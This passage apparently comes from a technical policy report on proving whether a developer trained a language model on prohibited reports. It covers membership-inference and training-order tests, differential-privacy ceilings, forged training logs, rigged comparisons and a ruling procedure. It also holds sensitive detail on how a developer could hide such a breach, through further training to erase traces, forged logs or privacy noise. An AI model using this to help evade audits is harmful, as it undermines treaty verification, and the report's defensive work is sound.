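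The OLMo-Detect benchmark could also mislead readers about how recency affects detection. The average AUC of the zlib ratio was 0.59 for data from the first stage (pre-training), 0.78 for mid-training data and 0.67 for data from the last stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the mid-training peak to the type of data, because that stage contained the easily detected maths problems.

### What post-training leaves behind

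Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and its twin through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

| After | Average effect (nats per token) | Share of original effect | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
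|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Training on preferences | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

Scores became more variable, so the AUC fell more than the average effect did. The AUC advantage over guessing fell from 0.267 to 0.197, or 74% of the original. For a collection test, d (the average effect divided by its spread) fell from 0.71 to 0.55. By the earlier formula, the experts would need about 52 matched pairs instead of 31 at the 0.1% level, a modest increase for a complainant with 10,000 reports.

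Post-training also changed which documents were easy to identify. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after the full recipe was only 0.32. The AUC for Stack Exchange posts, initially the easiest documents to identify, fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for scientific papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. A single-document test might therefore flag different reports in the original model and in the assistant built from it, even if both calculations are correct.

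These results depend on a reference model that had identical post-training. If the respondent released only the assistant, the complainant would need a reference model with similar post-training. Otherwise, it would also measure the effects of post-training.

The recipe did not include the disputed documents themselves. A developer could use material from the reports as problems for reinforcement learning, and score-based tests might miss this. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that practised on benchmark problems but received rewards that did not depend on the reference solutions. The model's behaviour on those problems changed, but probability-based tests did not improve correspondingly.

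### Traces of the training order

Although the trace of one document fades, the order of a whole training run can remain detectable for much longer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this order. The test relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it saw later in training. The tester takes a sample of texts from a known training run, scores each one on the suspect model, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between score and position in the run. If the developer of the known run shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated to it, ρ should be close to zero.

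The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a training run supplies an enormous number of texts. For small values of ρ and a sample of n texts, the test statistic is approximately

t = ρ × √n

With a ρ of 0.01, t is 1 for 10,000 texts, which could easily happen by chance, and 10 for a million texts, which almost never would. The p-value can be calculated without comparison documents because the shuffle was random.

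Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after 544 billion further tokens, and the order of a later version's first pass after 2.3 trillion. It also showed that a widely used Pythia model, described in published records as trained on the deduplicated Pile, had almost certainly been trained on the version with duplicates.

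This test shows which training run a model came from, not whether that run included a particular report. It could help the panel if the respondent had built its model on another developer's, and that developer was known to have trained on the reports. The panel could also use it to check whether the released model came from the run that the respondent declared. Both uses require an ordered sample of the run's training data.

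Some of the tested models were merged, meaning that a developer had averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions. All the versions came from the same base model, so averaging would not dilute the base model's trace. If a developer instead averaged a model trained on the reports with one that was not, the average would keep roughly half the effect, provided the changes in the weights were small, and the experts would need about four times as many pairs.

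Developers also quantise models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This adds rounding errors to the scores. Banaei and colleagues compared two implementations of the same model that differed only in 16-bit rounding, and a document's score typically changed by 0.00023 nats per token, about 1% of the effect of one exposure. Quantising to four bits is much coarser and could cause larger errors. Random errors would largely average out over a collection, but the experts should quantise the reference model in the same way to avoid a systematic difference.

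### What hiding the trace would cost

To hide its use of the reports, a developer could train on them early in its main run, which would need no extra computing if the run was already planned. It could also keep training the model after an accusation. If this further training cut the effect to a fifth of its original size, the experts would need about 25 times as many pairs. At the 0.1% level, they would need about 770 pairs with an exact twin and 5,300 with a published checkpoint. The complainant has enough reports for either, but a bias in the comparison documents equal to a tenth of the original effect would now be half as large as the remaining effect.

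Making a large model forget data through further training could take a lot of computing. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo 7B, with 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo 1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget to the same degree. If that relation, which rests on only two models, held for larger ones, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 5 trillion tokens to match the 50 billion of the OLMo 2 1B experiment. That is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 100,000 times the computing needed for one pass over the reports. A verifier that could not detect the original breach might well notice a training run of that size.

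The developer might also lose what it wanted from the reports. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of having seen the questions faded during later training. Knowledge that also appears in published papers would last longer, but the developer would not have needed the reports to get it. Heavy fine-tuning can also damage the rest of the model. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest traces of training order predicted ordinary text much worse than their base models. Their losses were 4.5 to 5.6 nats per token, compared with about 3 for the base models, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 5% to about 1% or less.

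Nobody can yet say with confidence how long the trace of one document lasts in models much larger than 1 billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues followed individual documents through the last 50 billion tokens of one small model's training, about 1% of the total, because repeating the first 4 trillion was beyond their budget. Wei and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion parameters, but varied the timing of documents only in models with 1 billion. The OLMo 7B experiment measured accuracy on benchmark questions, which is cruder than log-likelihood, and the estimate for Llama 3 405B is a calculation from its training settings. The respondent could therefore argue that a negative result means little if the reports might have come early in training. This would hardly help its defence, because forgetting makes a test miss real breaches and does not explain a positive result for a model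 that was not trained on the reports.

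## Differential privacy as a ceiling on the evidence

Later training weakens a document's trace by an amount nobody can predict exactly. A developer can instead limit the trace from the start by training with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model. Developers use it to protect people whose personal data appears in training text. It also caps the strength of any evidence the complainant's experts could get from the model.

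### The definition

Training on the same data can produce many different models, because the software makes random choices along the way. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) controls how far the two probabilities can differ. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. If ε is 0.1, the record can raise the probability of any outcome by up to about 11%, and if ε is 2, it can multiply that probability by up to 7.4. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this limit. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

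### How private training works

Abadi and colleagues also described DP-SGD, now a widely used method of private training. For each update, the software picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one. It then clips the gradients, which means that it shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

If C is 1 and three records have gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 4, the first two stay the same and the third shrinks to length 1. No record can now move the sum of the gradients by more than 1, however unusual it is.

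Next, the software adds random noise to the sum. For each of the model's weights, the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a setting the developer chooses. The software then divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that if the gradients are private, the model built from them is also private.

Finally, every update reveals a little more about the data, so a program called a privacy accountant keeps a running total. Choosing batches at random lowers this total, because an outsider doesn't know which updates used a given record. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 updates, each using about 1% of the data, with a σ of 4 and a δ of 10⁻⁵. For the same training, the best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34 and their own method gave 1.26. The stated ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the model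 may leak much less.

### The limit on any test

A membership test flags some of the models that training could produce and passes the rest. Let S be the models it flags, and suppose that D contains the disputed record and D′ does not. The definition then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Dividing by the false-positive rate gives a limit on the likelihood ratio of a positive result:

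likelihood ratio ≤ e^ε + δ / false-positive rate

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that no further calculation on the model can beat this limit. The limit holds even for experts who have the full weights and know how the training worked. Better scores, gradients and thousands of reference models would not help them. Checkpoints would not help either, because the privacy accounting already includes what every update reveals.

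The table shows what a positive result could achieve at different values of ε, if δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest probability from a 1% prior | Prior needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 73% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 52% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 29% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.1% |

At an ε of 2, no test could raise a 1% prior above 7%. At an ε of 8, the ceiling is so high that it gives a respondent little protection. Differential privacy also limits how much a negative result can show. At an ε of 2, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below about 0.14, so a negative result could lower a 50% prior only to about 12%.

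The likelihood-ratio ceiling of 7.4 matters little to a complainant that has only a single-document test. In the OLMo 2 experiment, which used no differential privacy, a flag on one document had a likelihood ratio of only 3.8.

The limit applies to the actual false-positive rate, which the complainant may have measured badly. Suppose the respondent proved that an ε of 2 covered the disputed material as a whole, and the complainant's experts still reported a likelihood ratio of 80. Training could not explain a ratio that high. The panel would have to conclude that the experts had misestimated their error rates, perhaps because their comparison documents were biased.

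### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides what a record is. It could be a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything from one person or source. The 10,000 reports could therefore count as many thousands of records or only one.

To find the limit for k records, start with a dataset that contains none of them and add them one at a time. Each addition can multiply a probability by e^ε, so all k can multiply it by e^(kε). The allowance for rare outcomes grows too:

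true-positive rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely with differential privacy, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The next table applies the formula to those values.

| Sequences | Highest likelihood ratio, ignoring δ | Total allowance for rare outcomes |
|---|---|---|
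| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 (one report of 5,000 tokens) | 22,026 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 485 million (e²⁰) | 0.8% |
| 12 | 26 billion | 46% |
| 13 | 196 billion | Over 100% |

With 13 sequences, the allowance exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer limits the test. Three of the disputed reports would fill about 15 sequences, and the whole dataset would fill about 49,000. A developer might work directly from its noise settings to prove a lower limit for a group, but it could not just quote the figure for one sequence.

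Even if differential privacy protects each record, it may still be possible to prove that a developer trained on a collection of them. At an ε of 2, a test with a 1% false-positive rate could flag up to 7.4% of the sequences used in training. For a collection of 10,000 sequences, that is up to 740 if the developer used them all, compared with about 100 if it used none.

These are limits on what a test could find, and real tests may find far less. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times, in the fine-tuning data of four models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then gave each model the text preceding an item and checked whether the model completed it. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model completed 95% of the items that had appeared 20 times. After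 private fine-tuning with an ε of 5, none of the four models completed any item in 9,600 attempts, and a membership test had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.50. For an item repeated 50 times, the formal limit on the likelihood ratio would have been e²⁵⁰. But the researchers tested items individually, and pooling them might have revealed more.

A developer could also treat the whole controlled dataset as one record by clipping the combined gradient of all its reports in a batch. With an ε of 2, the ceiling of 7.4 would then apply to a test of the whole dataset. The developer would first have to label the reports as coming from one source, and those labels could become evidence against it.

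### What private training costs

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Training took 100,000 updates, with an average of about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Large batches are important because they spread the same amount of noise over more records. The team tested about a million passages from the training data by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

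Private training greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6% for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible ending for a passage, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 3 1B 61% and GPT-2 48%. Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), puts private training about five years behind ordinary training.

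Making the model larger does not easily close this gap. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with up to 778 million parameters and found that, for a given amount of computing, the best model size with differential privacy is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. Sometimes more computing brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher ε. Part of the difficulty, according to Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, is that the noise grows as a model's layers get wider, but the clipped signal does not. By their formula, quadrupling the width of the layers doubles the noise relative to the signal.

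Private training also makes it harder for a model to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and used software to check the claims. The average share of supported claims was 33% before fine-tuning and 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, it was 34% at an ε of 16 and 32% at an ε of 8. In separate experiments, a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it.

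No language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been published with fully private pre-training by December 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September. Developers can apply differential privacy to larger models during fine-tuning, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software library for private training, reports that Google has done so with models of several billion parameters. If a respondent claimed to have pre-trained a leading model privately, the claim would go far beyond the published results, and the model's quality would itself be a reason to doubt it.

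### Protecting people and hiding a breach

A developer that trains on medical notes or private messages has a good reason to use differential privacy, so the panel should not treat its use as a sign of concealment. But the method limits the trace a prohibited report leaves in the model just as it limits the trace of a patient's letter. A treaty that encouraged differential privacy would protect the public but weaken the statistical tests available to future complainants.

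The conflict is smaller than it looks, because differential privacy limits how much the data can affect anything a model does, including answering questions. Suppose a model trained without the reports would have a 1% chance of learning to answer a certain laboratory question correctly. If a guarantee with an ε of 2 covered the whole collection of reports, training on them could raise that chance to at most 7.4%. A developer that hid the collection this thoroughly would still be in breach, but its model would learn little that was found only in the collection.

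A guarantee for each sequence leaves more room to benefit from a breach. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma's answers essentially do not reflect a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but that the model can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. A model could therefore learn a method described in 50 reports despite the noise added during training. The reports as a group would also leave a trace, but Noor and colleagues' results suggest that existing tests might miss it. The model could then pass every test the complainant ran, despite having learned something useful from the reports.

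### Checking a claim of private training

A respondent would have to prove that it used differential privacy. Its claim should state ε, δ, the unit of protection and the stages of training that the guarantee covers. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect data that the model has already learned in pre-training. Private pre-training also does not protect data used in later ordinary fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues gave VaultGemma ordinary fine-tuning, it completed 46% of the items that had appeared 50 times. VaultGemma's guarantee is also weaker for repeated text, because it counts each repeated sequence separately and Google's data could include the same document up to seven times.

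The verifier would then examine the code. *JAX-Privacy* warns that private training is hard to implement correctly and to audit because its parts have to fit together closely. A developer might clip the average gradient of a batch, as many do for other reasons, instead of each record's gradient, or might leave out the noise. Noor and colleagues found that clipping each record's gradient without adding noise reduced leakage in some models but not in others. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of items completed after 50 repetitions rose from 62% to 83% with clipping alone.

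A verifier could also rerun part of the training, but to reproduce an update exactly, it would need the random numbers that generated the noise. Anyone who has those numbers can subtract the noise, so the privacy guarantee would no longer hold against the verifier. To preserve the guarantee, the rerun would have to take place on computers that both sides trust, and the random numbers would have to stay there.

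Testing the model can disprove a claimed guarantee more easily than confirm it. If the verifier planted random records in a trial run of the same training code, and a test caught 20% of them at a true false-positive rate of 1%, the ratio of 20 would be incompatible with an ε of 2. Word-for-word copying could be even stronger evidence. Suppose a model that had not trained on a certain passage would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing it in response to a prompt. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, training on one sequence containing the passage could raise that chance to only about 1 in 8.5 billion. If the respondent's model produced the passage, either the guarantee was false or the passage had appeared in several sequences.

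A membership test that finds nothing does not confirm the stated ε. Noor and colleagues tried ε values of 3, 5 and 8, and their test performed close to guessing at all three. The corresponding ceilings on the likelihood ratio are 20, 148 and 2,981, so the panel could not tell from such a test which ceiling applied.

### Evidence from outside the model

Differential privacy limits only what someone can infer from the model and anything calculated from it. It does not limit what a party can show with other evidence, such as the developer's training records, a purchase order for the reports, or an engineer's memory of loading them onto a server.

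Suppose the panel starts with a prior of 1% and hears an engineer whose testimony is 50 times more probable if the developer trained on the reports than if it did not. Her testimony alone would raise the probability to about 34%. If a guarantee with an ε of 2 covered the whole collection, a test of the model could multiply the odds by at most 7.4. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, together they could raise the probability to 79%, enough to meet a 75% threshold.

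## Rebutting the claim and reaching a ruling

Once the complainant has a positive test result, the respondent will try to explain it away. The panel needs rules for hearing both sides, and it has to assume that either might cheat.

### A protocol for two suspicious states

Ertan and colleagues describe a copyright dispute with three parties. The prosecutor has access to the accused developer's model and presents a text and a membership score. The accused wants to limit its liability and keep its data secret, and may have reworded the text before training. The judge cannot see the training data and rules by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

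They therefore require a test to be robust, meaning that rewording changes a score by less than some known margin. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and rewording can lower a score by up to 0.3. A score of 1.5 would stay above the threshold after rewording, but a score of 1.2 could fall below it. They found that the single-document tests in their rewording experiments did not meet this requirement, and they conclude that membership tests are not enough on their own.

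The protocol assumes that only the accused might cheat. A complaining state might also cheat, to damage a rival's industry or obtain its secrets. It could choose comparison documents that make any model look guilty, or post the reports on public websites and then accuse developers whose software collected them. The respondent could supply the wrong model, forge its training records or lie about which documents it left out. In a version of the protocol for disputes between two states, neither side should control anything that decides the result. A custodian would supply the documents, neutral laboratories would run the test, and the panel would approve the threshold.

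### "The model read something similar"

The respondent's most natural defence is that its model learned from related texts. Authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise a book as evidence of training, but Zhang and colleagues point out that web pages about the book could explain it. In the treaty dispute, the respondent would point to the published papers. This is a good answer to a test with poorly matched comparison documents, but a poor one if the test uses a sealed random sample, because papers published before the draw cannot bias such a test.

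Near copies are harder to deal with. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as a member if the training data contains anything within a chosen distance of it. A treaty with this definition would cover a lightly edited copy of a prohibited report, but also a lawful journal article that reprinted a paragraph from the report. Negotiators would need an exception for published text, and the experts should remove shared passages before scoring.

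In the hypothetical trial that Rezaei and Liu describe, the accused discredits the test with look-alikes of the items allegedly in the training data. The accused doesn't need to know how the test works. It can search public data for similar items, generate new ones or slightly alter items known not to be in the training data. Rezaei and Liu compare the problem to matching bullets with guns. Examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% when the right gun was always among the choices, and 1.5% in a similar study without that guarantee.

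This defence could defeat a complainant that named individual reports. It is much weaker against sealed pairs, because every released report is already compared with a near neighbour. The panel should still let the respondent propose look-alikes, provided both sides accept that the developer never used them. Otherwise, a guilty respondent could submit documents it had trained on and call the flags false alarms.

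### Forged training records

The respondent might also produce a training log that does not contain the reports. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how a developer could forge one. For each update, software tries many substitute batches that leave out the disputed item, and records the one whose gradient is closest to the real batch's gradient. A verifier who reruns the training from this log gets almost the same checkpoints. This worked for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. It failed for unusual items, so a report full of rare measurements might be harder to hide.

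Whether the forgery succeeds depends on how small a mismatch the verifier can detect. Honest reruns also differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared forged mismatches with these honest differences on four small models. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference at two finer levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times at the coarsest. At the coarsest precision, replacing one item in a batch of 100 sometimes produced a mismatch no larger than an honest difference.

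The second case is closer to the treaty dispute, because the 5,000 released reports would be scattered through a large training run, mostly one to a batch. But the forger would need to succeed thousands of times, and Suliman and colleagues found that the mismatch varied enormously between items and stages of training. Their largest model had under 6 million parameters, so nobody knows how well such forgeries would work for a large language model.

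A stricter verifier could require an exact match. Baluta and colleagues, whose argument Suliman and colleagues discuss, say that a rerun with the original hardware, software and random seeds should match exactly. Suliman and colleagues got exact matches on the same type of chip with the right settings, but not on a different type. A panel that required an exact match would therefore need access to the original type of chip, or it would reject genuine logs. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving that a developer has removed data from a model, proposes defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches.

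Even a log that passes every check may be weak evidence, because it shows only that the developer could have produced the model without the reports. If guilty developers can produce such logs almost as easily as innocent developers can, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The log would be more convincing if the developer had committed to its data and their order before training, because the developer could not then search for convenient substitutes.

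### A rigged comparison

The respondent may accuse the complainant of choosing biased comparison documents, which Zhao and colleagues warn an accuser could do deliberately. In the false alarm described earlier, where dataset inference wrongly flagged one blogger's posts, a classifier that saw only the text could barely distinguish the two sets (AUC 0.52). A complainant could deliberately cause the same error by counting several passages from one report separately, and a check of the wording alone might not reveal it.

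This is the respondent's best defence if the complainant collected the comparison documents itself. If the documents came from a sealed sample, the respondent would have to argue that someone tampered with the draw or the files, which the panel could investigate.

### Word-for-word reproduction

A long, exact reproduction of a report would be harder to explain away than a slightly raised score, but only if the model would not have produced the passage without training on it. Cooper and colleagues used a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. With it, they got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

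Their remedy is to try the same procedure on N matched documents that the developer did not use, and calculate

p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 sealed reports, a released report would reach a p-value of 0.001 only if no more than four sealed reports scored at least as high. If the experts tested all 5,000 released reports this way, they should expect about five false alarms from an innocent developer.

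Longer exact matches are stronger evidence that a passage was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages thought to be unseen, a likelihood ratio of about 4. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, a ratio of 18.5. The second ratio is probably too low, because the only "unseen" passage that the model reproduced at that length turned out to have been in the training data. But the "unseen" passages came from newer entries, so differences in date may have affected both ratios.

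Experts with access to token probabilities can also detect memorised passages that the model would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author to set the threshold. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data, so a model's failure to reproduce the reports would not clear the respondent.

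Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that a model can reproduce a text exactly without having been trained on that exact text. Cooper and colleagues reply that this work did not account for near copies in the training data, and that a calibrated comparison can still support a claim of memorisation. Even if they are right, showing memorisation would not settle a treaty dispute when a near copy appeared in a lawful journal article, because the model could have memorised the passage from there. Extraction is therefore most useful for long, unpredictable passages that exist only in the controlled dataset.

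### Running the test

The panel could order the following procedure before anyone opens the sealed reports:

1. The complainant's experts file their score, reference model, number of pairs, threshold and rules for excluding a pair. Anand set a good example by fixing four predictions before his main experiment and reporting the one that failed.
2. The respondent files a hash of its model's weights and states its defences, so that the laboratories can prepare suitable controls.
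3. A neutral laboratory prepares clean control models, trained on the published papers but not on the reports, and positive controls, which also trained on the released reports.
4. An official replaces the models' names with codes and randomly labels the reports in each pair A and B.
5. Two laboratories, one acceptable to each state, score the documents separately and file their results.
6. The official reveals the labels, and the panel publishes all the results, including those for the controls.

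If the test flagged a clean control, the panel should not rely on it until the experts had explained why. If it missed the positive controls, a negative result for the respondent would be weak evidence of compliance. The positive controls must be trained on each report only once, mixed with a large amount of other text, because heavy fine-tuning would make the reports too easy to detect. Even if the test detected five out of five positive controls, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

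Using two laboratories guards against faulty software and dishonest analysts, but it does not double the evidence. Both laboratories score the same model on the same pairs, so a rigged split would mislead them both. If their results differ by more than rounding errors, the panel should find out why before ruling.

### The ruling

Suppose a licensed laboratory has reported that a copy of the released reports is missing, and the panel sets the prior at 10%. The test has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and would detect 80% of breaches. Both laboratories report a positive result for the respondent's model, and the controls behave as expected. As calculated earlier, such a result has a likelihood ratio of 800 and raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 99%.

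But the respondent claims that someone rigged the split so that its model would fail. The clean controls make this less likely but do not exclude it, because a split chosen to incriminate one developer's models might not affect others. The panel puts the chance at 2% and assumes that a rigged split would always produce a positive result. The probability of a false alarm is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

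The ratio falls to 0.80 / 0.021, or about 38, and the probability that the model was trained on the prohibited data falls to about 81%. With the same power, a false-positive rate of one in a million would raise the ratio only to 40.

| Chance that the split was rigged | Likelihood ratio | From a 1% prior | From a 10% prior | From a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 89% | 99% | 99.7% |
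| 0.5% | 133 | 57% | 94% | 98% |
| 2% | 38 | 28% | 81% | 94% |
| 5% | 16 | 14% | 64% | 87% |

If the probability is 81%, the panel could find that the developer trained on the reports if it required 75%, but not if it required 95%. If the panel put the chance of rigging at 3% instead of 2%, the probability would fall just below 75%. Nobody can measure that chance to within one percentage point, so the panel should explain how it chose its figure for the chance of rigging and what it would have ruled with other figures.

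A ruling against the respondent would cover only some unidentified part of the released reports, and the panel would still have to decide whether the respondent's government was responsible.

### Consultations, inspection or a finding of breach

If panels found against the respondent in 100 cases, each with an 81% probability of breach, they would be wrong in about 19. That may be too many for a public finding of breach, but the same evidence could easily justify a closer look. The decision-theory rule described earlier gives a different threshold for each use. The table is based on the assumption that a needless consultation does a quarter as much harm as missing a breach, a needless inspection does equal harm, and a wrongful finding does three times as much. Negotiators might choose other weights.

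| Use of a positive result | Probability required | Ratio needed from a 10% prior | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultations | 20% | 2.25 | A flag on one report named in advance, using a nearly exact reference model (ratio 3.8, giving 30%) |
| Triggering an inspection | 50% | 9 | A collection test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate after allowing for bias (ratio 16, giving 64%) |
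| Finding a breach | 75% | 27 | The sealed-pair test with a 2% chance of rigging (ratio 38, giving 81%) |

Consultations would let the respondent explain where its data came from before the accusation became public. They would also warn a guilty developer, which might delete records or train the model further. The treaty should therefore require the respondent to preserve its records and deposit the model's weights as soon as it receives a request for consultations.

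An inspection is more intrusive, and a complainant might want one mainly to learn a rival's secrets. Suppose states accused 100 developers, of which 10 were guilty. The collection test in the table would lead to inspections of about eight guilty developers and four or five innocent ones. This seems tolerable if the inspectors are neutral and disclose only whether they found the reports. Rezaei and Liu would also use a positive result only to justify further investigation. They studied single-item tests, so their objection applies less to sealed pairs, but the risk of tampering is still a reason for caution.

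The panel should therefore order an inspection before it rules, even if the test result already meets its threshold. If inspectors would detect a real breach 60% of the time, an inspection that found nothing would lower the probability of a breach from 81% to about 63%, which is too low to rule against the developer. If inspectors found the reports in the developer's training records, the panel would have little need for the test result.
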